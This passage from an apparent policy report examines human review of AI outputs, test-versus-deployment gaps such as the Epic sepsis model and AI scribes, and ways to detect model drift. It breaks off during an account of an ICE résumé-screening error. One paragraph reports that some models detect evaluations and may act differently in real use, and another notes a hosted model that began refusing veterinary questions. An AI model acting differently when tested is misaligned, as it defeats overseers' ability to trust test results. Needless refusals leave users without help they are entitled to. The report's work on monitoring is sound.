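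After the agent failed visibly, participants fixed a silent defect 12 times out of 24 if it came in the very next task, but only once in 11 if one correct function came in between. A single success may have been enough to make people relax. But only six participants saw a correct function in between, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't consider the result conclusive.

Research on older automation has found a similar pattern. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. It therefore seems likely that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves, but how much smaller is uncertain. The earlier example of an office whose detection rate falls from 70% to 40% assumes a larger drop than Wolfe found, where detection fell from 84% to 70%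 when targets became ten times rarer. Reading a letter also differs from scanning an image for a known object, because the reader may not know what kind of error to look for.

### Do oversight rules ask the impossible?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks this kind of evidence undermines policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that staff be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful.

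Green argues that people can't do what these policies ask. People are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's advice, so they follow bad advice, override good advice, and sometimes add their own biases. The policies therefore give little protection, but they make it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial tool, because the agency can say that a person has the final word. If the tool then causes harm, the frontline employee who approved its output can get the blame instead of the officials who bought the tool.

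Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify an algorithm's role in a decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could review the justification and evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval before using the algorithm.

His concern applies to current federal policy, although he wrote before it existed. Under Kupor's reasoning on hiring, for instance, a tool could be exempt from mandatory testing because a human reviews its outputs, even if that review works less well than the agency believes.

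People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's algorithm to show some of them wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records.

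This is some of the best available evidence that public employees can correct an algorithm's mistakes on the job. It also suggests that they can do so when they have information that did not come from the algorithm, as the hotline workers did. A doctor who was in the room when the patient spoke also has such information, but a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary of a case file has nothing to compare it with.

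People also make too little use of good tools. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. On these cases, at least, doctors who reviewed the model's answer may often have made it worse.

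That result supports Green's view that people are unreliable judges of algorithmic advice. But it weakens his concern that human review hides a tool's flaws, because here the tool was better than the reviewers. An agency in that position would need to know whether its staff's corrections improve the output, not just how many they make. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

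Gaube and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis, and warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent. Unlike Green, they explain how to design oversight that can work, with trained people who have enough time and the authority to intervene, and others who watch for patterns across many outputs. The experiments support this more moderate position. Reviewers catch some errors, often a substantial share, and training, feedback and independent information probably help. Green is right that an agency should have to show that its own staff can catch its tool's errors before it relies on either.

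Experiments on reviewers can't show whether oversight rules lead governments to adopt tools they would otherwise reject, which is the other half of his argument. Testing that would require comparing what agencies adopt with and without such rules.

### Trained staff with real stakes

Participants in lab experiments have little at stake. The West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total. One of the programmers described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would have checked serious work more carefully. Federal staff might do better than these participants, since a wrong denial of benefits can cause someone serious hardship and an examiner may have to defend the decision on appeal.

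But real jobs also give people reasons to approve AI drafts. A claims examiner may have a daily quota, and sending back a draft may take ten minutes and an explanation, while accepting it takes one click. Experiments seldom include such pressures. They also last only an hour or two, so they can't show how someone's skill and suspicion change over a year of checking drafts that are almost always fine.

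Errors are also more common in these experiments than they would be with a good tool. The coding agent's work was defective in four tasks out of six, ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong in three cases out of six for the doctors who received flawed advice, and the aircraft advice was wrong about half the time. Researchers use high error rates because a participant would have to review 5,000 outputs to see 50 errors if only 1% were wrong. But participants then see errors often enough to expect them, unlike staff using a good tool. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those an AI makes by itself.

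Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how often radiologists miss cancers when cancer is rare and when it is common. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the readers in the session also knew it was a study and that no patient was waiting for the result. Still, if the hospital had relied on the session alone, it would have underestimated how many cancers its radiologists missed in the clinic.

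## Where test results and results in use diverge

Tests of AI systems can mislead in the same way as that single mammogram session. A pre-deployment test measures how often one version of a system, given certain instructions, made errors on certain cases, as the tester defined them. If any of these differ in real use, the error rate may differ too. A tool can therefore pass its test and perform badly from its first day in use. This is a separate problem from silent drift, in which a tool starts well and gets worse without anyone noticing.

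### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

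Epic's documentation listed an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

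Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%) at the alert threshold the hospital used. Yet it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, 18% of the total, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors were already giving timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients with sepsis that the model caught.

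Much of the gap came from what each side counted as a correct answer. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Both are proxy outcomes, which developers use because they are easier to measure than the outcome that matters. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in essence built a model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss. His team used a definition closer to Medicare's and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

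A federal agency could make the same mistake by testing a hiring tool against past hiring decisions. A high score would show that the tool agrees with past managers, but not that it picks people who do the job well.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of the same model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which is as good as Epic had reported. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. Michigan later resumed them.

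In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust using their own patients' records. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The first version, which ran silently in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. This time Epic's figures held up, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

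Even an accurate AUC doesn't show how many alerts a hospital's nurses will get. When Wong and colleagues (2026) set the new version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. The score at which the model caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Michigan's threshold at Emory would set off many more alerts than using Emory's own.

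The new results also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded those who developed sepsis in their first hour without a routine blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers also counted sepsis only if a clinician had eventually ordered tests and antibiotics, so cases that nobody recognized are still missing from the results.

### Error rates for AI-drafted notes

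The error rates given earlier for AI-drafted clinical notes come from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 mock consultations in 18 experiments, each with different instructions or a different workflow. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The reviewers counted 1.5% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes as hallucinations and 3.5% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts as omissions. Of these, 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions were major errors.

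Doctors sign whole notes, however, and the 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each. At that length, there was roughly one major hallucination for every five notes and two major omissions for every three notes. The rates also average all 18 experiments, including versions the team rejected, so they don't describe any one tool.

The results differed greatly between experiments:

| Instructions to the model | Major hallucinations in 25 notes | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
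|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Same approach, more detailed prompt | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract facts first, then write the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |

The more detailed prompt included instructions to list each medicine with its dose, always state whether the patient had drug allergies, and record important symptoms the patient did not have. It also let the model write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. The fall from four major hallucinations to one could be chance, but the fall in omissions is more convincing. In another series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to zero. However, the team compared prompts on the same consultations it used to improve them, so the best prompts may do less well on new consultations.

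Asking GPT-4 to extract the facts first produced six times as many major hallucinations, even though that step seems like a sensible precaution. Newer models might handle it well, but nobody could have known its effect on GPT-4 without testing it.

A scribe's vendor usually writes the main prompt, so one test can cover every doctor who uses it. With a general-purpose chat tool, each doctor writes her own. VA OIG found that the department did not centrally evaluate the prompts its staff had shared or their outputs. Doctors also choose what to paste in, whether a full transcript, a few rough notes or ten years of records. A rate of 1.5% from one setup is therefore a poor guide to the next note someone drafts with Copilot Chat. VA could test a small set of popular prompts and recommend the best, but the results would not cover doctors who changed the wording.

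Reviewers can also get very different error rates from the same notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. AI models flagged possible errors, and two models from different families then tried to refute each one. By this strict standard, 31% of notes had at least one error. Doctors who checked samples of the confirmed errors upheld 32 of 33.

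When Fox and colleagues gave the reviewing model more lenient instructions, the share of proposed errors it accepted rose from 9% to 79%. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample contained an error, depending on the standard. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Some of that range probably reflects how researchers counted. An agency that compares a vendor's error rate with its own needs to know that both rates use the same definition of an error and the same unit, such as sentences or notes.

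### Easy cases and changing tools

Test cases are often easier than real ones. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five simulated visits. The human notes scored higher for all five visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). NEJM Clinician reported that speakers had accents in two of the visits, one had background noise, and both speakers wore masks in one. The Hospitalist reported that the gap was wider with noise and masks, so a test using only clear recordings would have overstated how well the scribes work in a busy clinic. Contracts kept the researchers from interpreting results for specific vendors, which makes the test less useful to a hospital choosing between them.

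Invented cases may be too easy even when the testers try to make them hard. Fox and colleagues wrote 40 of their consultations themselves and put traps in 30, such as details that scribes tend to mishandle. Errors appeared in 18% of notes on the consultations with traps and 14% of notes on the other 10. The error rate was more than twice as high, at 43%, for notes on recorded British consultations, in which real doctors saw actors playing patients.

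A single run of each case can also miss errors, because generative systems usually choose their words partly at random. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) warn in a National Institute of Standards and Technology report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, that an AI system may behave very differently when given the same input twice. If a scribe gets a certain visit wrong one time in ten, a tester who runs that visit once will usually miss the error. Asgari's team set the model's randomness to zero, which makes prompts easier to compare but hides variation that doctors might see in daily use.

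The product may also change after the test. Copilot Chat could not search the web when VA OIG reviewed it. VA has since reported that web search is on, so the tool can now draw on pages that no earlier test covered. Customers may not know when a product changes. None of the three scribes that Fox's team tested provided a version number, so the researchers could record only the dates they collected the notes. Keeping up is hard even when vendors announce their changes. Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult to adapt to vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before using them.

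A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use. A simple formula like Epic's first sepsis model can't detect a test, but a generative model might detect that a patient's story is unusually tidy or that a task resembles a published test. The risk is probably greater for agents that can take actions than for a scribe, which does the same task in tests and in use. Testers can make detection harder by using realistic cases, and can compare test results with a sample of real outputs.

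### When real people use the tool

Testers usually give a model all the relevant facts, but real users don't always know which facts are relevant. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave ten medical scenarios to three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. Without a user involved, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time.

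The researchers then asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in these scenarios. Those who consulted one of the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. A comparison group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying home, in 56.3% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the comparison group.

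In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined closely, the user's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many users did not include it in their final answers. Small differences in wording also affected the models' advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

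Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real users, predicted these failures. Models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. When another AI model played the patient, results were better than with people, and the two sets of results were only weakly related. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, and the participants weren't really ill, but an agency could easily have the same problem with a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. An applicant might not mention that their spouse had just started work, as a tester would, because they don't realize it matters.

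Results in use also depend on the trained professionals who review the AI's output. In a 2024 pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that 11.5% of the rated drafts contained hallucinations, 18% had omissions, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. These rates include only errors that the physicians noticed, and the physicians had volunteered to try the tool.

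The 18% is close to the 15.4% of notes in which Fox's team found omissions, so a test on simulated visits can come near a clinic's results. But the products and reviewers differed, and the match may be luck. Both figures also describe drafts rather than the notes doctors signed. Some physicians in the pilot changed an average of 2% of the AI's words and others changed 69%, so the same scribe could leave very different numbers of errors in their patients' records.

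### What tests catch cheaply

Testing is still worth paying for because it finds common errors quickly. Ontario's auditor general looked at tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. Each scribe wrote notes on two simulated conversations, and all 20 made mistakes in at least one (*Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds*). Nine invented information and 17 missed key details. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed (Canadian Healthcare Technology, *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). Two conversations can't establish an error rate, but they are enough to show that a tool sometimes gets prescriptions wrong.

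Tests are also good at finding errors that recur in a particular kind of case. Two of the three scribes that Fox's team tested wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no examination was possible. A clinic could test for this error in an afternoon with a few recorded calls, then tell its doctors to check that part of the note or ask the vendor to fix it. Asgari's team tested the fact-extraction step on mock consultations, so the team could reject the step without exposing a patient to it.

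Testers can also know the right answers in advance, which is often impossible in live use. They can give several products identical cases and include dangerous situations that a clinic might see once a year. A hospital could have run the sepsis model on its own patients for a few months before showing nurses any alerts. It would have learned how many alerts to expect and, by checking its records, how many sepsis cases the model missed.

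Field monitoring needs these results as a baseline. Suppose a clinic that never tested its scribe finds hallucinations in 12% of this month's notes. It can't tell whether the scribe has become worse, cases have become harder, or the rate has been 12% all along. Similarly, if doctors start changing fewer words, the drafts may be better or the doctors may be reading them less closely.

A clinic with a fixed set of test visits could rerun each one several times and have reviewers apply the original standard. If the scribe now makes more errors on the same visits, the product has probably changed. If it does as well as before, the clinic should look at its patients, its microphones and how its doctors use the tool. The clinic would need to keep the test visits private so the vendor can't tune the product to them, and add new ones when it finds errors the old set missed.

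## Long-run studies of models that lose accuracy unnoticed

Silent drift can have several causes, and they need different repairs.

Sometimes the cases change. If millions of people start earning money through delivery apps, a model that selects tax returns will score many returns unlike the ones its developers used to build it. The relation between a case and its outcome can change too. Once fraudsters learn that large refunds attract attention, they may claim small ones, and a small refund stops being a sign of honesty. Upstream data can also change. If a VA laboratory switches the units for a blood test, the model goes on producing scores from the altered numbers. With a hosted tool, the vendor may replace the model behind a department's chatbot. Staff may also use a tool for something new. A benefits office might approve a tool to summarize claim files, then learn that examiners use the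 summaries to decide which claims look weak. Even if the summaries are as good as before, nobody has tested whether they are good enough for that use.

Michigan's nurses noticed that they were getting too many sepsis alerts. People may notice slower drift only if they follow a model for years.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

The longest federal study comes from VA. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues used 2003 admissions to VA hospitals to build seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function during a hospital stay. Some were regressions, which add up weighted risk factors, and others used machine learning, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees). The researchers then ran the unchanged models on the next nine years of admissions and compared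 the predictions with what happened to the patients.

They looked at discrimination and calibration. Discrimination, which the AUC measures, is how well a model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match the actual frequency of the event. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of injury, about 100 of them will be injured.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that all seven models maintained their discrimination, with AUCs of roughly 0.75, but that their calibration got worse because they predicted too many injuries. This overprediction grew over time for the regressions and stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

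The predictions became less accurate partly because the share of patients with kidney injuries fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that was right in 2003 and still predicted 770 injuries per 10,000 patients when only 620 occurred would overstate the risk by about a quarter. But if every patient's true risk fell by the same proportion, the model would still rank patients in the right order, and the AUC depends only on that order. A manager who saw only the AUC would therefore have seen no sign of the problem for nine years.

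Whether this matters depends on how the hospital uses the scores. If it has enough staff to check on 50 patients a day and picks the 50 with the highest scores, good ranking is enough. If it orders an extra test for everyone with a score above 10%, it will now test people whose real risk is about 8%.

The gap between predicted and actual rates can become much larger than it did at VA. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 its average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 its average predicted risk was 7.6% and only 2.8% died, so it predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Its AUC showed no consistent decline. Better care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on risky patients, which would raise the predictions even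 as deaths fell.

An agency may slow drift by choosing a newer kind of model, but it can't avoid it. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, Davis (2017) found that every method lost some calibration. Regressions generally lost more, but one type that penalizes large weights did about as well as the random forest at predicting deaths.

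### When an outdated model flatters hospitals

Drift can also mislead managers who never look at individual scores. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examines a VA model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization, a procedure in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. VA can use such a model to compare its 18 regions fairly. If a region has more injuries than the model predicts for its patients, its care may be worse than elsewhere.

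The researchers ran the model on 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019. Only 75 injuries occurred for every 100 it predicted, so most regions appeared to be doing better than expected. When the researchers corrected the model, they found that 16 regions were performing as expected and that two were increasingly underperforming, which had been hard to see with the outdated model.

Retraining the model every year, five times in all, brought the ratio of actual to predicted injuries from 0.75 to 0.94. Monitoring its calibration and updating it only when calibration worsened did better, with a ratio of 1.01 after one retraining and two smaller corrections. Updating a model that doesn't need it can make its calibration worse. In a simulation reported in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, models that were never updated were better calibrated than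 updated ones when the event rate stayed constant, presumably because the updates followed chance fluctuations.

National averages can hide drift that affects some patients more than others. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tested models that predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models were trained on VA operations from 2013 and their performance was tracked through 2023, using 1.7 million operations in total. Accuracy and calibration declined in all three models. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating that model helped both groups but did not close the gap.

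The updates restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration, but it then caught a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start. The other two models regained their calibration but not their accuracy. Men had about ten times as many of the operations as women, so an update fitted to all patients mostly fits men. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory and tested many measures, so the general finding that gaps between groups can change is more reliable than any single trend.

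### Four systems in daily use

These VA studies applied models to old records, so nobody used the scores to treat patients. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems for 18 to 24 months each while clinicians at a large healthcare organization were using them. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds in that time.

| What the system predicts | AUC in validation, then after the first six months of use | Calibration slope, same periods | Time until the outcome is known |
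|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, then 0.78 | 1.01, then 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, then 0.75 | 0.99, then 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| A diagnosis | 0.84, then 0.82 | 1.02, then 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| Harm within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, then 0.79 | 1.03, then 0.89 | 7–30 days |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. In the first six months, the intensive care model's AUC fell by only 0.01, but its slope dropped to 0.88. The scan model lost more discrimination than the others and less calibration than most, so an agency should track both.

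The decline in calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patient population. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when a model ran. An association across four systems in one organization doesn't prove that the missing data caused the decline, but it suggests monitoring the data feed as well as the patient population.

### The same chatbot, months apart

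A tool that drafts text usually gives no risk estimate to calibrate, so researchers look for drift by repeating the same questions. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, by asking whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and telling the model to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve, since half the numbers were prime. GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 50% to 76%.

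In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the common reading of the study's first version as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The 500 numbers in that version were all prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March model called almost everything prime and the June model called almost everything composite. They concluded that GPT-4 had never really been checking for divisors and that only its default guess had changed. They argued that a model's capabilities stay much the same after its initial training, but its behavior can vary a lot as the company fine-tunes it.

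Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers and still found the drop. Both results can be right because the two teams tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, while Chen and colleagues chose composites at random, and about four in five of those are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March model often classified these easier numbers correctly. The June model also failed to follow the instruction to think step by step, and its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March model. Without that instruction, the March model scored 60% and the June model 51%, a much smaller difference.

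If an agency's prompt stopped working because the model's behavior had changed, rewriting the prompt might fix the problem, but it wouldn't help if the model had lost an ability. In either case, the outputs would be wrong until someone noticed. OpenAI also offered both of the dated versions that Chen and colleagues compared at the same time, so a customer could have stayed on the March version, but OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months.

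*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. Facchini had language models decide whether to fund startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months with 248,400 requests. Of the four models in the first round, providers had retired two by the following year and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Every model favored these graduates in every round. An agency still relying on the first audit a year later would have correctly expected the fourth model to have this bias, but overestimated its size.

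Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes on a larger scale in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). Every hour for more than four months, they sent a short prompt to 189 hosted models and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the first word or word fragment of its answer. A statistical test on these probabilities found 37 likely changes. The method costs about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 or more for the alternatives they tested. However, only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on one popular service returned the probabilities. A detected change might also come only from new hardware, so someone still has to check whether the answers got worse.

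That check should cover different kinds of tasks separately, because a single average could hide changes like those described in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026). The paper reports that a hosted model changed between June and August but kept the same name. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary cases.

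Repeat tests also need a measure of how much a model's answers vary when the model hasn't changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the versions that Chen and colleagues tested gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked the same question again. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the vendor made an unannounced change, but a single repeat can't rule out chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares answers from consecutive days with two answers from the same day. For every model, answers varied more between days than within a day, which is better evidence that the chatbots were changing.

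### How an agency can detect drift

Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges in monitoring, although some of the basic methods are decades old. The cheapest is to compare the cases a model sees now with those in its test. Suppose 50% of the claimants in a benefits office's test were under 40, 30% were from 40 to 59, and 20% were older. Now the shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. A common statistic, the population stability index, adds up the following for each group:

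(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The three groups contribute 0.022, 0 and 0.041, for a total of about 0.06. Consumer lenders conventionally treat values under 0.1 as minor and investigate values over 0.25.

These cutoffs don't necessarily track errors. If the model is just as accurate for older claimants, even a large shift does no harm. But if Congress changes who is eligible, the model's answers could become wrong while the claimants look exactly the same and the index stays at zero.

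Tracking calibration can catch that kind of change because it uses outcomes. Davis and colleagues developed a system that does this and used it in the 2025 surgical study. The system keeps a curve that converts the model's predicted risks into the frequencies seen in practice, and adjusts the curve slightly whenever a new outcome arrives. A second program tracks the gap between prediction and reality, raises an alarm when the gap has reliably grown, and picks out the recent cases that reflect the new pattern. A further test on those cases is used to decide whether to leave the model alone or apply one of several corrections, the simplest of which raises or lowers all the predictions together. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reported that the system was highly accurate in tests on simulated data.

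When a check simply counts errors, a cumulative-sum chart can reveal a small increase that no single week would. Suppose an office checks 100 randomly chosen AI-drafted letters each week. It normally finds two errors and wants to know if the rate doubles to four. It sets an allowance of three, halfway between, and calculates:

new total = old total + this week's errors − 3

If the total is negative, the office sets it to zero, because a negative total from good weeks could hide later problems. The office investigates when the total exceeds five.

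| Week | Errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 (alarm) |

No week had more than five errors, so a rule requiring action at six would have missed the change. With these settings, the chart would take about six weeks on average to detect a doubling and raise a false alarm about once in eight years. A lower limit would catch drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

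These figures assume that the checkers stay equally good at finding errors in the letters. If the error rate doubles while their detection rate halves, they will still find about two errors a week and the chart will stay flat. The office can guard against this by occasionally including letters with known errors.

### Late, missing and altered outcomes

A chart lags when the outcomes that go into it arrive late. In the hospitals in Kopanitsa's study, doctors might wait up to eight weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and the model kept running in the meantime. Missing or late inputs were visible immediately, so they could serve as an early warning. Checking inputs can't replace checking outcomes, because a model can go wrong even with complete data.

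Rare outcomes also delay checks. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that checking a model takes at least 100 to 200 cases with the less common outcome, such as death. About 1% of patients in the VA surgical study died within 30 days. VA as a whole had nearly 400 such deaths a quarter, but at that rate a hospital that performs 2,000 operations a year would need five years to reach 100. It could pool its data with other hospitals, but might then miss a fault in its own data feed.

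Practitioners often complain that they never learn some outcomes. Suppose the IRS examines only the returns its model flags, and fraudsters switch from claiming large refunds to claiming small ones. Examiners may still find fraud in most of the large refunds they check, so the model will look as accurate as before, but nobody will see the fraud it now misses. Examining a random sample of unflagged returns would reveal that fraud.

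Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of kidney injury for each of 1,000 patients. Doctors take the patients off drugs that could harm their kidneys, and 150 are injured instead of 300. The model now appears to have predicted twice the true risk. If staff lower its predictions to 15% to match, and doctors act only on risks above 20%, the doctors will stop intervening and the injuries will return.

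ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. In the simulation, using one model could make it less accurate and also damage other models that learn from the same patients' records. A hospital that monitors each model separately might not see why another model is failing.

Recording what staff did after each prediction would let analysts compare patients who had the same score but different treatment. The comparison would be imperfect, since doctors probably treat the patients they are most worried about. Ignoring a random share of the warnings would make the comparison more reliable, but a hospital can't ethically withhold treatment it believes will prevent harm. A tax agency can more freely leave some flagged returns unexamined, but it wouldn't learn whether those returns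 were fraudulent.

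## Reported cases of wrong AI outputs that left a federal agency

Between May 2025 and March 2026, six cases became public in which wrong AI outputs got past a federal agency's own checks. News reports and court records describe the errors and sometimes what happened next. Studies of reviewers, tests and drift, by contrast, measure errors that researchers planted or looked for.

### Recruits sent to the wrong course

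In the fall of 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was trying to hire 10,000 people by the end of the year and used an AI tool to sort résumés. Recruits with law enforcement experience needed only four weeks of online training, while the rest had to take an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia. Two officials told NBC News in January 2026 that the tool put everyone with the word "officer" in their résumé into the online group, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. That group included people who had written that they hoped to become ICE officers. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reports that it also included compliance officers, who check that companies follow rules.

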